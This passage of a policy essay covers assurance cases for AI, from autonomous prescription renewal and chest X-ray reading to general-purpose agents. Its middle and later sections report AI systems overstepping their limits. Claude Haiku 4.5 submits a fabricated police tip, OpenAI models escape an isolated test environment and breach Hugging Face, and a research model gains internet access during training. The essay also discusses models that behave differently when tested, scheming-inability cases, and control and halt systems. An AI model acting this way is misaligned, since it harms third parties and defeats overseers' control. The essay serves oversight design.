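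The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for AI renewals. An assurance case does not make a company responsible if its customers have to waive their claims.

Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* criticised the pilot for having no plan for an independent evaluation, but the state has since started one. Seven months after launch, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, though Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fierce Healthcare says physicians will review a 10% sample of renewals in the next stage, whereas the agreement requires them to review every renewal for 1,000 more patients.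 The state should resolve this discrepancy before the stage begins, because one version requires ten times as much checking as the other. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has expanded the experiment to three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

A product much like the hypothetical X-ray reader is already on sale in Europe. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first fully autonomous AI for medical imaging to carry the CE mark, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* (2022). *AI Enters the Radiology Department* explains that the software looks for 75 kinds of abnormality. If it finds none, it writes the report; otherwise, it forwards the X-ray to a radiologist. Before a clinic starts using ChestLink,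 Oxipit tests it on the clinic's own X-rays.

How much work ChestLink saves depends heavily on the patients. At one clinic that checks people for job applications and licences, it reports about 80% of the films on its own, according to Oxipit. According to Oxipit's summary of a Finnish study of past films from primary care, the software flagged 99.8% of abnormal films but cleared only 36.4% of normal ones. A panel judged 4,644 of the study's 9,579 films normal, so the software would have cleared about 1,700 films, or 18% of the total.

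About ten of the cleared films, or six per 1,000, would have been abnormal. That rate is six times the limit in the hypothetical case, but the limit covers only critical findings, and Oxipit reports that the software missed none of those.

A Danish study came closer to the comparison that the hypothetical group needs. It used X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). MedImaging reports that a commercial AI could rule out disease with no more critical misses than radiologists made. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger British study that compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. Such a comparison can show where the AI and the clinicians disagreed, but not any disease that both missed.

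All three studies used past films, so they support a claim about test performance but do not show how quickly a clinic would notice a decline. An authority considering a similar product should ask the clinics that already use it how many cleared films they re-read and how many misses they have found.

### A decision procedure

An authority can choose between a mandate and a monitored case by asking five questions about the system.

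1. Can someone other than the developer measure the errors? This requires a random sample of outputs and a way to establish the right answer for each. If nobody can do this, the authority should require human review and test the reviewers with planted errors. If the reviewers fail as well, it should refuse the system.
2. How many people would a serious decline harm before someone stopped it? The authority can multiply the monthly errors by the time needed to detect the decline and respond. If the result is too high, it can require a larger sample. Re-reading 800 of the hypothetical films each month, with an alarm at three misses, would reduce the wrong reports before an alarm from 30 to about 21.
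3. Can the organisation reverse the harm? A bank can refund a payment, and a hospital can recall a patient with a slow-growing tumour. A collapsed lung needs treatment the same day, so monthly sampling would come too late.
4. Is a fallback ready? The organisation needs enough people to take over all the work, and it should have rehearsed the change. Without them, staff will be reluctant to act on an alarm.
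5. Does the person affected have a right to a human decision? If so, a person with the authority to change the outcome must decide, however accurate the AI is.

The hypothetical X-ray reader could qualify for a monitored case only under certain conditions. The group can measure misses, though imperfectly. If the group took two weeks to investigate after the alarm, a fivefold decline would lead to about 39 wrong reports, most of which the group could correct by re-reading the films. The operating limits already exclude emergency patients, who are least likely to be able to wait for a correction. The fallback is adequate only if the group has signed its contract with outside readers. European privacy law may also require explicit consent, so the group should let any patient ask for a radiologist.

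The authority could start with a monitored reviewer. For two months, radiologists would read all the cleared films without knowing the AI's verdict. That would cover 8,000 films, enough to support the claimed miss rate if an expert panel confirmed no more than three misses. The group could then read only 10% of the cleared films, and return to reading all of them after an alarm or a major change to the scanners.

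## Assurance cases for general-purpose models and agents

Most of the assurance case for the hypothetical X-ray reader follows from its one intended use, including which films it may read and what counts as an error. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, since people use the same model to draft contracts, debug payroll software and ask about chest pain. It can also run as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision.

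### What a case loses without a fixed task

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method for the most capable general-purpose systems and suggested that governments might use it to check compliance with future regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) has since re-examined the method's foundations. A safety case needs a stated context. The X-ray reader's operational design domain (ODD) fits in a table of ages, views and scanners, but nobody can write such a table for everything people might type into a general-purpose model. If a developer settled for 50 subjects, 20 languages and 10 kinds of attached file, there would be 10,000 combinations. Requiring 3,000 faultless answers for each would bring the total to 30 million, and users could still ask anything within a subject.

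Hazards are just as hard to list. Engineers usually find them by asking how each function of a system could fail. The X-ray reader's function is to clear normal films, so its main hazard is clearing an abnormal one. A general-purpose model has no list of functions to start from because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover its capabilities after training.

*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but nobody had thought to forbid submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form with an invented sighting and submitted it. A spam filter stopped the tip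 before it reached investigators.

Testing is also less informative for language models. The X-ray reader cannot distinguish a test film from a patient's film, but a language model can sometimes detect signs of a test and respond differently. Three thousand faultless test results support a claim about service only if the system behaves the same way in testing and in service. If it doesn't, more tests of the same kind will not strengthen the claim.

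The number of uses also affects how much assurance clean tests provide. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, separates four claims made after 10,000 clean tests: that the testers saw no failure, that the model passed the test suite, that the system will not fail in service, and that it cannot fail. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At that upper rate, a charity whose agent sends 500 emails a month would see a failure about every seven months, while a system handling a million conversations a day would produce 300 failures a day. Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, worries about such problems, which are too rare for evaluators to see but common enough to occur in use.

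The organisations that deploy a model cannot fully close the gap themselves, because its supplier may update it without their agreement. A hospital that tested a model in March may be using a different version in April.

### Unsolved science and bounded systems

Austin Long, a doctoral student among the safety researchers at the University of York, thinks these difficulties are scientific and that better engineering practice will not remove them. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 November, starts from how engineers normally work. They first draw a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, some risks the designer is responsible for go unaddressed, and if it is too large, the designer has to address risks they cannot control. Engineers then limit the claim to an ODD and usually to intended use, leaving out deliberate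 attacks. Long argues that anyone who tries this on a highly capable AI immediately meets open scientific questions in agent foundations, a field of theory that asks, for example, what it means for a system to have a goal.

The boundary of an agent system is hard to define, because an agent may write programs, save notes that affect its later behaviour and pass work to other agents. If the programs and notes count as part of the system, it keeps changing after approval, but if they count as part of its surroundings, the designer has no duty to examine them. Intended use is also hard to define, because developers intend a general-purpose model to do more or less whatever its users reasonably ask.

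The most practical reply is to write the case for one deployment rather than for the model in general. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* takes this approach with an imagined charity whose agent reads donor records and sends emails. The charity can instruct the agent not to disclose confidential details, but the model processes that instruction as text along with everything else, so it does not limit what the agent can do. If the agent's account has no access to donors' bank details, however, engineers can verify this by examining ordinary access-control software, without a theory of goals. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to put a simple guard around a learned component works well here, because a conventional program can check permissions.

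This reply depends on the limits holding, and a sufficiently capable model may break them. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models escaped an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Long's objection is therefore serious for developers of the strongest models, who have to know what a model can do before they can trust the limits placed on it, but it matters much less for a hospital that gives a weaker model three permissions.

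### OpenAI's guidelines for training

After the breach, OpenAI made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. On 28 September the company published broader guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success.) Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI describes these as "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

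*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure in more detail. Someone other than the case's author looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A senior leader is directly responsible for the case and for the response to incidents. The team also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody finds a problem that invalidates the case, such as a new security flaw.

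Another rule pauses training automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This is a good design because the run stops even if the team is distracted or reluctant to act. In the hypothetical hospital, by contrast, a duty radiologist has to decide to switch the X-ray reader off.

The main weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which bears the cost of an idle run. No public authority has to approve the run either. The Royal Air Force similarly approved its own case for the Nimrod. OpenAI has since brought in outsiders from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the results.

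Employees also have to be able to dissent safely. In October, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and its writers acknowledge that other versions are circulating. But if they are even partly right about their colleagues' fear, the next person to write a dissenting report has a reason to soften it.

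### Reviews before wider release and the 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. The company reviews the safety of the model and its safeguards before each move to a wider group of users. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises what each stage relies on. "Alignment" here means training the model to behave as its developers intend.

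| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation afterwards |

This resembles California's three permits, except that the company reviews itself. The table also shows why the later cases are harder to write. During research, OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on containment that engineers can inspect. Once staff use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, which OpenAI considers a large increase in risk. From then on, the argument depends more on the model's behaviour, which engineers can only test,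 while the number of people exposed keeps growing.

OpenAI also has a central system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene by blocking the job's next request for model output. If the system fails or somebody tampers with it, it blocks all such requests until service returns, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public models have separate arrangements.

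The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. A faster switch would have helped if staff spent that time trying to stop the job, but would have made little difference if they spent it deciding whether to stop it. A safety case should therefore set its threshold for the whole interval from the first unauthorised act to the last output, and rehearsals should measure that interval.

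### The external review of DeepMind's case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case's top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Arguments that a model is incapable of causing harm are the first of four types in an early framework for advanced AI by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). They do not require proving that the model has good intentions, which is harder.

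DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning some grasp of its own circumstances. DeepMind concluded from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Six reviewers, who had little contact with DeepMind, each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They first read it and noted their concerns separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then modelled the system, worked out routes to severe harm, searched each step for defeaters and wrote three counter-cases arguing that the original case did not justify deployment. They followed Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0.

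The reviewers found DeepMind's case unusually clear for its field, but it lacked much of the information a decision-maker would need. DeepMind did not specify which system the case covered, so "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" was equally vague and might mean use by one research team or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind also had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

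The case also lacked triggers for re-evaluation. Barrett and colleagues wanted the argument to include the observed behaviour that would invalidate it. Such triggers are especially important for an inability claim, because developers keep trying to make their models more capable, and some of the abilities that must be absent for the case to hold also make a product more useful. The X-ray reader's case doesn't have this problem because it depends on the product's ability to find tumours, which suppliers have no wish to reduce.

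The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth, citing two accidents as counterexamples: the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 and a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike update does meet the threshold, and one good counterexample is enough to show that the premise needs more support.

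Some of the criticisms are weaker. The reviewers fault the case for departing from the rules of claims-arguments-evidence notation, which DeepMind never promised to follow. They also judge it by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. The missing system definition is still a serious flaw, because any approving authority would have asked for one at the start.

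Slow review is a further difficulty. The review appeared ten months after DeepMind described the model in June 2025, and four person-months of work covered only one round of comments. An authority that started a review after each release would usually be judging a model that its developer had already replaced.

### A bounded case for one agent

Suppose the hypothetical hospital group also wants an agent, built on an outside supplier's general-purpose model, to book follow-up scans. Each month radiologists ask for scans for 600 patients, and clerks have so far made the appointments. The group could write this case:

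| Part of the hypothetical case | Content | What enforces or measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent books scans as reliably as the clerks did and cannot open other records | A trial for the first half, inspection of the access software for the second |
| Permitted tools | View free slots, book or move a scan, send one of eight fixed messages | The agent's account has no other permissions |
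| Permitted data | Name, telephone number and type of scan for the patient whose request is open | The database releases one record at a time |
| First indicator | More than 12 of the month's 600 patients without an appointment after ten working days | Booking system |
| Second indicator | More than ten requests in a month that the software refuses as outside the permissions | Access log |
| Halt condition | One completed action outside the permissions | Software suspends the account and clerks take over |
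| Owner | Outpatient bookings manager | Authority to suspend the agent without asking anyone |

The agent's tools and data serve as the domain. The group has listed everything the agent can do in reply to a patient, so it does not have to list everything a patient might write. If the clerks used to leave 1% of patients without an appointment, the first indicator would give a false alarm in about 1% of months and would detect a tripling of that rate about 90% of the time. The second indicator, refused requests, gives earlier warning. A refused request harms nobody, but a sudden rise might mean that the supplier has changed the model.

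The case also limits the damage if the model behaves well in the trial and badly in service. At worst, the agent would book nobody. With about 30 requests each working day, the first indicator would reach its threshold after ten working days. About 300 patients would then be waiting, and clerks could still book them all. The agent could not disclose an X-ray report because it never has access to one.

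A reviewer would still find defeaters. For example, a patient might reply that they are coughing up blood, and if the agent answered with a reminder about parking, neither indicator would reveal the failure. The group could use simple software to send every reply except a choice of date to a clerk. That would make the agent less useful, but the group would no longer need to claim that a language model recognises emergencies. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice of updates, so that the group can repeat the trial on each new version before using it.

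This approach stops working when a permission is general. An agent that writes software may need to run any program on a computer connected to the internet, and a domain that allows this excludes very little. The assurance case would then depend on how the model behaves, and the evidence about that is the weakest. An authority could reasonably approve the booking agent and refuse the programming agent, even if both used the same model.

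No authority could examine thousands of bounded cases from scratch. A developer could supply a shared case covering the model's tests, known weaknesses and updates. Each deployer would then add its own permissions, indicators and owner, much as manufacturers and hospitals divide the work for NHS software. Somebody would have to check that the deployers' cases exist, because hospitals' cases are often missing in the NHS.
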